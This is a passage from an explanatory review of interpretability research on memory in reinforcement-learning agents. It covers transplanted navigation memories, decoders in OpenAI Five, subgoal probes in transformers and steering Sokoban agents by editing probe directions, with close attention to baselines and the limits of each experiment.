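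The controls therefore scored about 72% without any useful memory, well above the first agent's 62.9%. This is partly because the second agents attempted only the 95% of episodes in which the first agent had succeeded. Leaving out the failures would raise the first agent's own average to only about 66%, so something else in the second agents' training or starting conditions must also have helped. The 13-point gap is therefore a better measure of what the memory contributed than the 22-point gap between the two agents.

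The memory was equally useful for walking back from T to S. The second agent also used it to take shortcuts across floor that the first had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally across a room instead of following its sides. On episodes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path on the way to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back. In a further test, second agents without position readings often still completed trips of up to 5 metres, using only the transplanted memory and a record of their own actions.

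In the transplant described in the previous section, the memory goes back into the same trained agent. Here the recipient is another network that was trained to use the memories, so it works as a kind of decoder whose output is a walk. The result shows that the memory contains information about the layout that another network can learn to navigate by. The truncation test provides the evidence that the first agent itself depends on its memory.

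### Maps and detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw the floor plan directly from an agent's final memory. It marked which parts of the floor were free within 2.5 metres of anywhere the agent had been. They scored each drawing by its overlap with the true plan (the area marked in both, divided by the area marked in either). The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network led along the same paths. Some of the detail comes from what the decoder learned about houses in general. For instance, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. But the decoder for the untrained network could learn the same regularities, so the 20-point difference has to come from the memories.

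Other decoders estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, their average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders trained on memories from unrelated episodes. This baseline is weaker than the one for the floor plans because it leaves out what the agent can currently observe. At step 100, for example, the position 100 steps ago is the starting point, and the current position reading already shows where that is relative to the agent. At later steps the current reading is less conclusive, but it is still a good clue.

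The decoders made larger errors on positions that had been part of a detour. The researchers marked detours by hand in 216 episodes, and 62% of these episodes contained at least one loop, with an average length of 101 steps. They conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what matters for reaching the goal. Second agents with a trained memory cut out far more of the detours than those with an empty one, which fits this conclusion.

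Neither finding settles the matter. A decoder that guessed the past from the current position would also do badly on detours, because that position gives little information about a loop off the main route. The agent may also forget the steps it took in a detour but remember that the way was blocked, which would help a second agent avoid the dead end. Comparing trained and untrained networks on positions inside detours would be a more direct test.

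### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues found mixed evidence that agents with cameras build maps too. They could not use the transplant, because sighted agents already take almost the shortest route and leave a second agent little to improve, so they repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory gave an overlap of 40.1%, slightly less than the untrained network's 42.9%. But the trained agent did better when accuracy on free floor and accuracy on blocked floor were averaged, scoring 61.8% to the untrained network's 53.1%.

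The two measures can disagree because overlap depends on how much of the floor is free. If 43% of it were free, a decoder that marked everything as free would score 43% on overlap and 50% on the second measure, where 50% is no better than guessing. The untrained network's scores are close to this pattern, so its lead on overlap may mean very little. The trained sighted agent therefore shows a modest sign of a map, much weaker than in the blind agents. The researchers suspect that an agent with a camera can use easier strategies, while the blind agents had to build maps. A sighted agent might also store something sparser, such as a network of connected places, and get the details from its camera.

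Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with a Mole*, turned the transplant into a training method. At intervals along a sighted agent's route, they gave its memory to a group of blind helpers, which had to use it to reach nearby goals. They then used the helpers' mistakes to adjust the sighted agent's network, making its memory more useful to a blind agent. In a floor-plan test on these memories, overlap was a poor guide to usefulness. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 31.0% for overlap, and the one trained with helpers scored only 19.8%. But when the researchers planned routes on the decoded maps, those from the helper-trained agent worked for 66.5% of destinations, against 37.9% for the other. Bono and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. All the agents they compared had been trained, so the comparison can't show how much overlap an untrained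 network would have reached, and an untrained network did very well in the earlier test.

Some evidence also comes from a physical robot. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) analysed 262 runs of a sighted agent with a GRU memory. They report that the memory holds parts of the scene's structure and information the agent gathered while exploring.

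### Foraging

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a more open-ended problem than walking to a goal in a house with a fixed layout. Their agent lives in ForageWorld, an arena of 96 by 96 squares, and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. It eats cows, which wander and run out locally as it feeds, so it has to leave a feeding place and come back later. Each episode has a new arena and usually ends with the agent's death.

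The agents, which had a GRU with 512 units, explored a new arena in widening loops around the start and later returned to known feeding places by direct routes. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The researchers analysed 7,978 choices of a feeding place by five agents. The two strongest predictors were how recently the agent had visited a place and how many cows it had seen there. The agents also tended to avoid places where they had met more predators. This suggests that the agents remember something about individual places, although a recently visited place is also likely to be close by, and distance was not one of the seven predictors.

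For the memory itself, Simmons-Edler and colleagues used one linear decoder per lag. It predicts the agent's displacement, the distance along each of the arena's two axes between its present position and its position a given number of steps earlier or later:

predicted displacement = A h_t + b

Here h_t is the hidden state, A is a 2 by 512 matrix of weights and b is a constant. The researchers fitted the decoder by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights to keep the fit stable when many units are inactive or redundant. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future when positions were measured in the arena's frame, relative to the starting point, but stayed at chance when positions were measured relative to the agent's body.

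These results have two weaknesses. The first is that training directly pushed the agents to keep their position in the hidden state. An extra output had to report the agent's position relative to the start, the same frame of reference in which it could later be decoded, and training penalized errors in this report alongside the usual reward objective. The researchers also chose the weight of this extra loss partly by how well the memory encoded position.

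Without the extra loss, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance, and the agents earned less reward in large arenas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that reward alone did not teach these agents to encode their position. That may be too strong, since the agents' movement patterns hardly changed and a linear decoder can miss information stored in another form. Even so, the decoding results are mainly evidence of what the extra loss taught. The blind agents in houses had no such loss, but they received their position at every step, while a foraging agent has to work it out from its own movements.

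The second weakness is the baseline, which used only the average displacement over the given number of steps. It doesn't rule out the slow-variable trap, because a hidden state that stores only the current position would beat it. Suppose positions vary around the start, and the correlation between positions k steps apart is ρ. An agent far out to the east has probably come from further west and will probably go back there. The best linear guess of its displacement, in either direction of time, is −(1 − ρ) times its current position, and the share of the variance this explains is

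R² = (1 − ρ)² / [2(1 − ρ)] = (1 − ρ)/2

With ρ = 0.5, this is 25%, which would make the typical error about 13% smaller than the baseline's.

One finding suggests that the agents store more than their current position. If the decoders for the past and the future used only the current position, they should rely on the same units in the same proportions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the two sets of units overlapped but differed more at longer lags, especially in networks from which they had removed 90% of the weights. Comparing these decoders with a baseline given only the agent's true current position would show how much more the agents store.

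The future half of the result calls for caution. The blind agents' future positions could be decoded 10 steps ahead, but at long range the decoders' error in metres was no better than chance. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to backtracking, since an agent that knew it was heading for a dead end would not go there. Even where future positions can be decoded, showing that the agent follows a plan takes interventions like those on the Sokoban agent.

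### Tracing a decision to past observations

Researchers can also start from an agent's decision and look for the past observations that affected it, rather than choosing a fact to decode. An early attempt, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), shrank the LSTM's stored values by 1% at different moments of a game and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The paper calls this result preliminary, because an agent might be sensitive to any disturbance then.

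Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, developed a more systematic version. They built ten simple video games, each in two forms: one that shows everything relevant on the screen and one that hides some of it. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory on them. To trace a decision, they calculated how much a tiny change in each past screen would alter the agent's estimates of future reward. If Q(a) is the estimate for action a at the end of an episode and o_t is the screen at step t, the share of influence that belongs to step t is

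share(t) = Σ_a ‖∂Q(a)/∂o_t‖ / Σ_i Σ_a ‖∂Q(a)/∂o_i‖

where i runs over all the steps so far. Averaged over many episodes, this gives a curve of influence against time, which they call the recall density.

In the fully visible games, the current screen contains everything that matters, so earlier screens should have no influence. But in every game and with every type of memory, screens from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial share of the influence. This happened even though the agents could have bypassed their memory, using the network's direct connection from the current screen to the decision. Wang and colleagues call this influence of earlier screens value smearing. It fits the finding of Lambrechts and colleagues that memories keep some information about quantities that have no effect on the reward.

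Smearing might be harmless if the old screens only repeated what the current one shows. To test this, the researchers recorded episodes, added noise to a single screen, and ran the agent's network through both versions. All the other screens were identical, so any later difference must have come through the memory. In a pole-balancing game, one corrupted screen could still change the chosen action 50 and 100 steps later. Shuffling the first few screens of an episode also changed later decisions, even though the agent might normally see each of those screens. These examples don't show how often a corrupted screen changes an action, but they do show that a screen's influence can last a long time without being useful. An effect after 100 steps is therefore not enough to show that the agent remembers something relevant from that far back.

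A gradient can also understate an observation's importance, because it measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network stores the corridor's light as tanh(10x), where x is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The stored value is almost exactly +1 or −1, and a tiny change in x changes it by less than one ten-millionth of that amount. The gradient would therefore be close to zero, even though switching the light from red to blue would reverse the agent's choice. Replacing a past observation with a realistic alternative avoids this problem.

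Wang and colleagues also used their paired games to show that an agent's reward alone can hide differences in how well its memory works. Two of the memory designs earned nearly the same average reward on the partly hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471. Hiding information lowered the first design's reward by 0.090 less than the second's, which suggests that the first was better at reconstructing what it could not see. But adding the first design to an agent also lowered reward in the fully visible games by 0.091 more than adding the second did, and the two effects cancelled out.

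### When the past goes out of date

Old information that still influences an agent is a particular problem when the facts change. In the chained corridors of Shchendrigin and colleagues, where each new cue cancels the last, the LSTM worked even when corridor lengths were random. Another design they tested, whose memory contents fade at set rates, seems to work only when the cues change on a schedule that matches those rates. It succeeded every time when every corridor was five steps long, even with ten corridors in a row. When the lengths varied randomly between one and five steps, its success rate was 92% with one corridor, 43% with three, 3% with five and zero with ten.

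To check that the LSTM's gates were responsible for its success, the researchers compared it with a simple recurrent network without gates and with a GRU, in mazes with corridors of fixed length. The network without gates worked only in a few cases. The GRU did better, but adapted less well than the LSTM to corridor lengths it had not trained on. But in the simplest version of the cube-fetching task, where nothing needs to be overwritten, the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time, while three other memory designs never failed.

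Sometimes a new observation changes the meaning of an old one without replacing it. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) built mazes in which symbols along the way can invert, cancel, reset or repeat changes to a hidden cue. Several existing designs did worst on the combinations that required the memory to distinguish the most states. Their agent, an LSTM with extra memory slots, had a higher average success rate than a plain LSTM in eight of ten versions of one maze.

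In tasks like these, a probe's label should be the cue's current meaning. Suppose a light in a corridor shows red or blue, and in a random half of the episodes a later symbol reverses the colour's meaning. After the symbol, an ideal agent needs to remember only the updated instruction, which is statistically unrelated to the original colour. If it remembers nothing else, a probe for the colour would score 50%, and a researcher might conclude that the agent had forgotten the cue when it had used it correctly.

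### The goal was always in view

None of the navigation and foraging results above shows that an agent can remember what it is trying to do. The blind agents received the goal's coordinates at every step, along with a signal that told them when they were close, so they had the goal even when they could remember only a single observation. The rise in performance up to 1,000 steps therefore reflects what they remembered about the house. The physical robot also received its goal at each step. ForageWorld has no destination to remember, and the agent can always see its own hunger, thirst and tiredness.

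Finding the goal in one of these memories with a probe would be little evidence that the agent remembers it, because the current observation already contains the goal. To test whether an agent retains its goal, a researcher could show it the coordinates only at the first step and then repeat the truncation test. If the agent held the goal only in memory, its performance should collapse as soon as the last k observations no longer included the first one, however well the agent knew the house.

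## How early can an agent's aims be read from its memory?

The blind navigation agents received their goal at every step, so their memories could not be used to test whether an agent holds on to an aim. The video game Dota 2 is a better test because its only fixed objective is to win, and a team has to choose its own targets during the game. Two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base.

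OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, in April 2019, used five copies of one network, one for each hero. Each copy had its own 4,096-unit LSTM memory and acted about 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) ask whether this agent plans to attack a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

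In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small multi-layer networks, which they call hidden state decoders, to predict from the agent's hidden state which enemy building a hero would help destroy, which part of the map it would reach, and whether it would soon kill or die.

### Labels for events that lie ahead

A label for a future attack has to reflect how soon the attack comes as well as whether it comes. Raiman and colleagues used the rule

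y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and y_t is the output the decoder should give at step t. The label is 1 just before the tower falls and shrinks by the factor γ for every step before that. They set γ to 1 − 1/900. An event 60 seconds away is 450 steps away, so its label is (1 − 1/900)^450, or about 0.61. At 30 seconds the label is 0.78, and at 90 seconds 0.47. If the tower never falls, it stays at 0.

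The output therefore mixes probability with time. An output of 0.47 fits an attack certain to come in 90 seconds, or one with a 61% chance of coming in 30 seconds. For this reason, Berner and colleagues warn that the building predictions are not calibrated probabilities. For kills and deaths, the rule adds the two terms instead of taking the larger one, so several kills in a row count for more than a single kill.

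The training system made labelling harder because it delivered games in slices of 256 steps, about 34 seconds, before the games had finished. If a tower falls 60 seconds from now and the slice ends in 20, the slice doesn't include the fall. Raiman and colleagues used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing outcome. If that prediction is 0.50, the current label, 150 steps earlier, is 0.50 × γ^150, or 0.42. The correct prediction would have been 0.72, giving a label of 0.61. As the decoder gets better at predicting near events, its labels for more distant events improve too. Reinforcement learning agents commonly learn to estimate future reward in the same way.

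### Attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead

Raiman and colleagues compared the decoders' predictions with what happened in 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. They turned each output into a yes or no, using a threshold they had chosen on 4,000 other games. Decoders for agents with more training made correct predictions earlier. The researchers conclude that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

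In the first game against OG, the decoders pointed to the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to take them. When the team was about to take those towers, the decoders also pointed to towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later.

These lead times can exceed the 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, over which training traced errors back, because that limit applies to how the network learns, and a trained network can keep information for much longer. The agent also learned from estimates of reward far in the future. With its discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, a reward 14 minutes away still counted for about 37% of its value. Predicting an event 60 seconds ahead also doesn't require a memory of anything 60 seconds old, and a state that describes only the present might be enough.

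The figure of 30 to 90 seconds also depends on how predictions are counted. Raiman and colleagues plotted the earliest correct prediction of each event, which gives a decoder credit for one early alarm even if it then stops predicting the event. If any alarm in the 90 seconds before an attack counted as correct, a decoder that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have a 63% chance of raising one in the first 13 seconds of that period. Raiman and colleagues also report F1 scores, which penalise false alarms but don't measure lead time.

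### A forecast needs no intention

A spectator who sees five healthy heroes approaching a weak tower can predict that it will fall without knowing anyone's plans. The agent observed about 16,000 values at every step, including the positions and health of visible units, so it had most of the information a spectator would need for this prediction.

The decoders' results suggest that the hidden state supports forecasts of this kind. The decoders also predicted which of the team's buildings the enemy would destroy, something the agent cannot have been planning. These predictions kept improving until training ended at version 56,000, whereas predictions of the team's own objectives peaked around version 10,000.

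Training encouraged the memory to hold forecasts, because the same LSTM state feeds the agent's estimate of future reward, and its rewards depended on events such as kills, deaths and falling towers. But Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, use a small example to show that such an estimate doesn't reveal an intention. An agent can start by going up or down, and can collect a reward of 2 on either route. Both first moves have the value 2, so the values don't show which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues prove that researchers cannot in general recover the expected outcomes from the values afterwards, and propose recording those outcomes during training. A full hidden state may contain more information than the values do.

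Raiman and colleagues do not report how well the future can be predicted from the current observation alone. Their comparison with earlier versions of the agent shows that training made the future easier to predict from its memory, but this may be because a stronger agent summarises the situation better. The decoders were also nonlinear, so they may have computed the forecasts themselves rather than read them from the memory.

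According to Berner and colleagues, the predictor of the team's chance of winning also trained the LSTM directly, though its training signal had a very small weight. The predictors for buildings sent no training signal into the LSTM, so the finding about attacks avoids the problem with the foraging agents, whose training rewarded them for keeping their position readable.

Abandoned attacks are just as ambiguous. In the first OG game, two heroes attacked a tower, and the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. When enemy heroes chased them away, the probability fell back to zero. The drop could reflect a change of plan, as Berner and colleagues describe it, or just a good forecast that the two heroes would no longer help destroy the tower.

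Even a correct expectation of what the agent will do doesn't show which results of its actions it wants. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioural test. Suppose the agent had learned that the tower would fall whatever the hero did. If going elsewhere would then be just as good for the agent as attacking, its original reason for attacking was to bring the tower down. If it would still prefer to attack, the tower's fall was at most part of the reason.

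### What a baseline changes

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared two ways of predicting an agent's actions in Sokoban, though only five steps ahead. One predictor saw the agent's current state and action, and the other also saw its internal computations. One of the agents, MuZero, plans by searching through possible futures with a learned model of the game. With access to MuZero's plan, the predictor got all five actions right in 87% of cases, compared with 40% without it.

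For two agents without an explicit plan, DRC and IMPALA, the hidden activations helped only moderately. DRC is a recurrent network, and its state might store plans. The version of IMPALA in this study had no recurrent memory, so its activations came from the current observation alone and can only have helped by making that information easier to use. The same may be true of DRC, but Chung and colleagues do not settle the question.

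They also predicted whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. Here the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the square had no effect on reward. Simulating these agents in an accurate learned model of the game worked best. This was even more accurate than reading the plans of the agents that had them, so good prediction doesn't depend on finding an intention.

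Probes can also appear to predict less far ahead when they are compared with a stronger baseline. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, probed four language models as they wrote stories. The probes predicted the type of event at least four events ahead better than a guess based on how common each type was. They did significantly better than predictors that used only the text so far for just the next event.

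### Subgoals that nobody stated

In Dota 2, nobody knows for certain what the agent is aiming for at a given moment. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, built a task in which the current aim is always known. An expert program moves around a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, whose colours are numbered here from 0 to 7. It has to complete three subgoals in a set order, each of which requires visiting two particular colours in turn. The four possible subgoals are 0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, and 6 then 7.

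The researchers trained a six-layer transformer, mainly to predict the expert's next action from everything up to that point. The data contained no rewards or mention of subgoals. They then froze the transformer and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to identify the current subgoal. In the early layers, the probes were right about 30% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. In transformers trained for more than 100,000 steps, it fell near the output, perhaps because the last layer mostly prepares the next action. Within an episode, the probe gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the expert's moves provided more evidence.

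An accuracy of 50% is less than the history allows. The current observation shows where the agent and the colours are, but not which colours the expert has already visited, so the probe must be picking up something about the past. But after visiting colour 0, the expert is always on its way to colour 1, so for about half of the steps the last colour visited settles the subgoal. In the 16 training tasks, each subgoal is also followed by only two of the others, equally often. If all six walks take equally long, a rule that looks only at the last colour visited is right in

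(3 × 100% + 2 × 50% + 25%) / 6

of cases, or about 71%. The transformer may keep track of the subgoals imperfectly, or it may store part of the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read.

To test whether the frozen transformer could act on a subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues trained an internal controller for each one. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e of one layer at every step:

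e ← e + Ue

Each controller learned to make the transformer reproduce the expert's actions for one subgoal. The researchers then switched the controllers on in the right order for a new task with 12 visits, in which none of the transitions between subgoals had appeared in training. Without the controllers, the transformer would succeed about once in a million attempts. With them, it had a high success rate, especially when they acted near the middle of the network. They worked less well in later layers, although the subgoal was still readable there, so an aim may be hard to change even in a layer where it is easy to read.

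In a second environment, a state space model controlled a simulated four-legged robot that walked between coloured areas. Here another network learned to produce suitable controllers without subgoal labels. Switching on a "go to blue" controller at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, success rose from 10% to 24%.

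These results show that the frozen networks can turn a subgoal into a long series of suitable actions. They are weaker evidence that the networks hold subgoals of their own, because each controller stayed on for as long as its subgoal was supposed to last, so the networks didn't need to remember it.

### Held in memory, or inferred from behaviour?

Nobody gave the transformer a subgoal, so it could only infer one from the expert's behaviour, which is why the probe did better as a walk went on. If an agent has a goal from the start, a probe should be able to read it before the agent's moves reveal it.

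Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem in studies that used brain scans to predict people's free choices, with about 60% accuracy, several seconds before they reported deciding. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) pointed out in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* that people don't choose at random. A classifier given only the previous choice predicted the next one 62% to 64% of the time, so the scans might have shown only a trace of the previous choice.

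*Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) replied that a trace of the previous choice would have to be very clear. If the previous choice predicts the next one 63% of the time, a scan would have to reveal the previous choice with about 88% accuracy to predict the next with 60%. When the researchers trained their classifier on the previous choice instead, they could not decode it. One could easily run the same check on OpenAI Five by testing whether its memory reveals the last tower the team attacked more accurately than it reveals the next. This could rule out a simple trace of the last attack, but not a forecast based on the current situation.

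An experiment can separate a goal the agent holds from one inferred from its recent behaviour only if that behaviour doesn't reveal the goal. The corridor with the shuffled coloured doors meets this condition, because every goal requires the same moves until the agent sees the doors. A probe given only the observations and actions since step 2 can do no better than guess, so if a probe of the memory does better, the agent has held the goal since step 1. Transplanting the memory just before the doors would then show whether the agent acts on that goal.

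In a related experiment, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) took the hidden state of a recurrent agent that had already settled on a solution and put it into a new episode, where there was no recent behaviour to draw on. The agent typically needed 50 steps to settle again, compared with about 250 from a normal start. Randomising the parts of the state that the analysis had singled out eliminated this speedup.

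After a swap, it is important to follow the agent to the end of its task. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which researchers replaced a language model's state with one from another point in the same chain of thought. The model then had a 0.70 probability of mentioning the new state's candidate answer next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

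A researcher could run a similar test on the transformer in the grid by switching on the controller for one subgoal along a stretch of path that fits two subgoals equally well, then switching it off before the routes divide. If the transformer still favours the first subgoal, its KV cache must have kept information that didn't show in its behaviour.

OpenAI Five chose its own targets, so a researcher could not assign them in this way, but could erase its memory 60 seconds before an attack and let it rebuild the memory from the last five seconds of play. If the team attacked the same tower just as often, the situation alone would explain the choice. If it often chose another tower, the older memory mattered, but the erasure might have removed the agent's knowledge of unseen parts of the map rather than its target.

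## Does the agent act on the plan that a probe finds?

In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the agent sees the whole board at every step, so erasing its memory would not hide any of the level from it, whereas doing so in Dota 2 could hide part of the game. The agent can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a single bad push can make a level impossible to solve, for example by trapping a box in a corner.

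The board shows everything that matters for the next move, so the agent gains little from remembering what it saw earlier. If its memory helps, it probably holds work already done on the puzzle, such as a plan. As in Dota 2, successfully predicting the agent's moves would be weak evidence that it has a plan, so researchers altered the supposed plan to see what the agent did next.

Most of this work studies the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three LSTM layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in a row. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 has 1.29 million parameters. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 64 numbers for every square, 32 in the LSTM's internal store (the cell state) and 32 in its output (the hidden state),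 and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours. The agent learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues looked for the agent's plan by training probes to predict two directions for each square. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. In the best layer, probes with 160 weights reached a macro F1 score of about 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent. Probes given only the observation of the same square reached 0.25 and 0.23.

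This baseline is easy to beat because it covers only one square, while the memory for that square can reflect the whole board. When the researchers gave both probes a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline for boxes rose to 0.52, while the memory probe rose only to 0.95. The comparison still shows that the network has already computed where the boxes will go, and that it stores the result for each square at that square in a simple form.

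Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes with 10,240 weights on a whole layer of the memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than the baseline. If they had tested only for a list of moves, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

Holding the agent still shows the memory's effect more directly. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, which gave the network 15 extra passes over an unchanged board. During the wait, the arrows became steadily better at predicting the agent's later moves. A network without memory would have computed the same thing at every step, so the improvement must have been carried in the memory.

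The extra time also helped the agent solve levels. In one set of levels, a box and a target are at the far end of a corridor, and another target is at the corridor's mouth with a box right beside it. The obvious first push therefore blocks the corridor permanently. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to solve that many when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with the agent extending its plan backward from the far end in stages and detecting the conflict only when the plan reaches the mouth.

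DRC agents seem to take extra steps to give themselves time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. They counted 13,702 loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of which started within the first five steps. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

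On hard levels, the plan that a probe read at the start of a loop had an F1 score of 51 out of 100, compared with 68 at matching moments outside loops. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops, though a worse plan also has more room to improve. A probe trained to tell whether the agent was in a loop scored only 31, compared with 13 for always answering "yes". The agent may loop for a reason without storing the fact that it is looping.

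### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues changed some of the arrows to test whether the agent follows them. Adding the probe's weights for "right" to the 32 numbers stored for a square makes the probe more likely to output "right" there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent chose the short route. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of a similar size.

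| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box routes in layer 3 give the clearest result, because random edits there almost never worked. Random edits to the agent's own path succeeded more than a quarter of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points in layer 3. Some of them probably disrupted the short path enough to send the agent the other way. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success fell much further for the agent's path than for the box routes. Much of the effect on the agent's path therefore came from closing off the short one.

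Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. It used 200 levels with a corridor that a box could block, all of which the agent failed when it had no time to think. The researchers added a single arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor. Making this edit in layer 2 was highly effective at getting the agent to move the box out of the way and solve the level. Editing the agent's own path thus changed what it did with a box, as one would expect if the network checks different parts of its plan against each other.

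### Good forecasts, weak levers

Bush and colleagues designed their steering levels so that a second route was always available. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult levels from a standard collection, where most alternatives to the agent's chosen move are bad. They also made the edits more precise. Adding a probe's weights to the memory always raises the probe's output by the same amount, which may be too little or more than necessary. They used the formula for the smallest edit given earlier, but left the memory alone if the output had already reached the target α:

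h′ = h + p̂ · max(0, α − h · p), where p̂ = p / ‖p‖²

Suppose the probe's weights for the desired answer are p = (2, 1), so that p̂ = (0.4, 0.2), and the target output is α = 10. For the memory h = (−3, 1), the probe's output is −5, which is 15 below the target. The edit adds 15 × (0.4, 0.2) = (6, 3) and gives (3, 4), where the output is 10. Adding p instead would raise the output only to 0. For h = (5, 2), the output is already 12, so the edit changes nothing, whereas adding p would raise it to 17.

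For probes with several possible directions, the researchers also set the outputs for the other answers to zero. They had to tune α because low values had no effect and high values made the agent act erratically.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits with the intended effect, average | Edits with the intended effect, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the next push, for each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
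| Direction of the agent's next move, for each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, with an F1 score of 74, but edits based on it work less often, with an average effect of 5.5%. It would be reasonable to use this probe for forecasting, but it would work poorly for controlling the agent.

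The box-direction probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, but this doesn't show that the network kept those moves in memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which starts afresh from the board at every step, and a probe on its activations predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When a level has only one sensible solution, a network can work out the same distant moves again at each step.

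Even for box directions, about half of the edits failed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits seemed to work only when they would not get a box stuck. To allow for this, they calculated a best-case score by trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. But three tries will succeed more often than one whatever caused the failures. If each edit to the agent's direction had an independent 7.1% chance of working, at least one of three would work 1 − 0.929³ = 19.8% of the time, close to the measured 20.7%. The same calculation gives 13.2% for the next target, which matches the measured figure, and 87% for box directions, slightly above the measured figure. The best-case scores therefore do little to show whether the agent was avoiding traps.

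Edits to the agent's direction worked 7.1% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues and 98.8% of the time for Bush and colleagues, but the two tests were very different. Bush and colleagues marked a whole route as closed, at every step, on levels with another good route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent or box stood, so the memory for the surrounding squares still held the old plan. On a simple level with two equally good paths, they too could choose the agent's path with the agent-direction probe. On an almost empty level, they steered the agent with box directions for four steps, and when they stopped, it worked out a shorter route and took it. An edit can therefore fail because the agent corrects it.

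### Reading the plan without a probe

Results from the 2024 study also hint that the probes were more complicated than necessary. Each layer stores 32 hidden-state numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. Some single channels predicted the agent's next action about as well as a probe that combined all the channels. These single channels also scored an average of 5.9 F1 points higher than features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into learned components.

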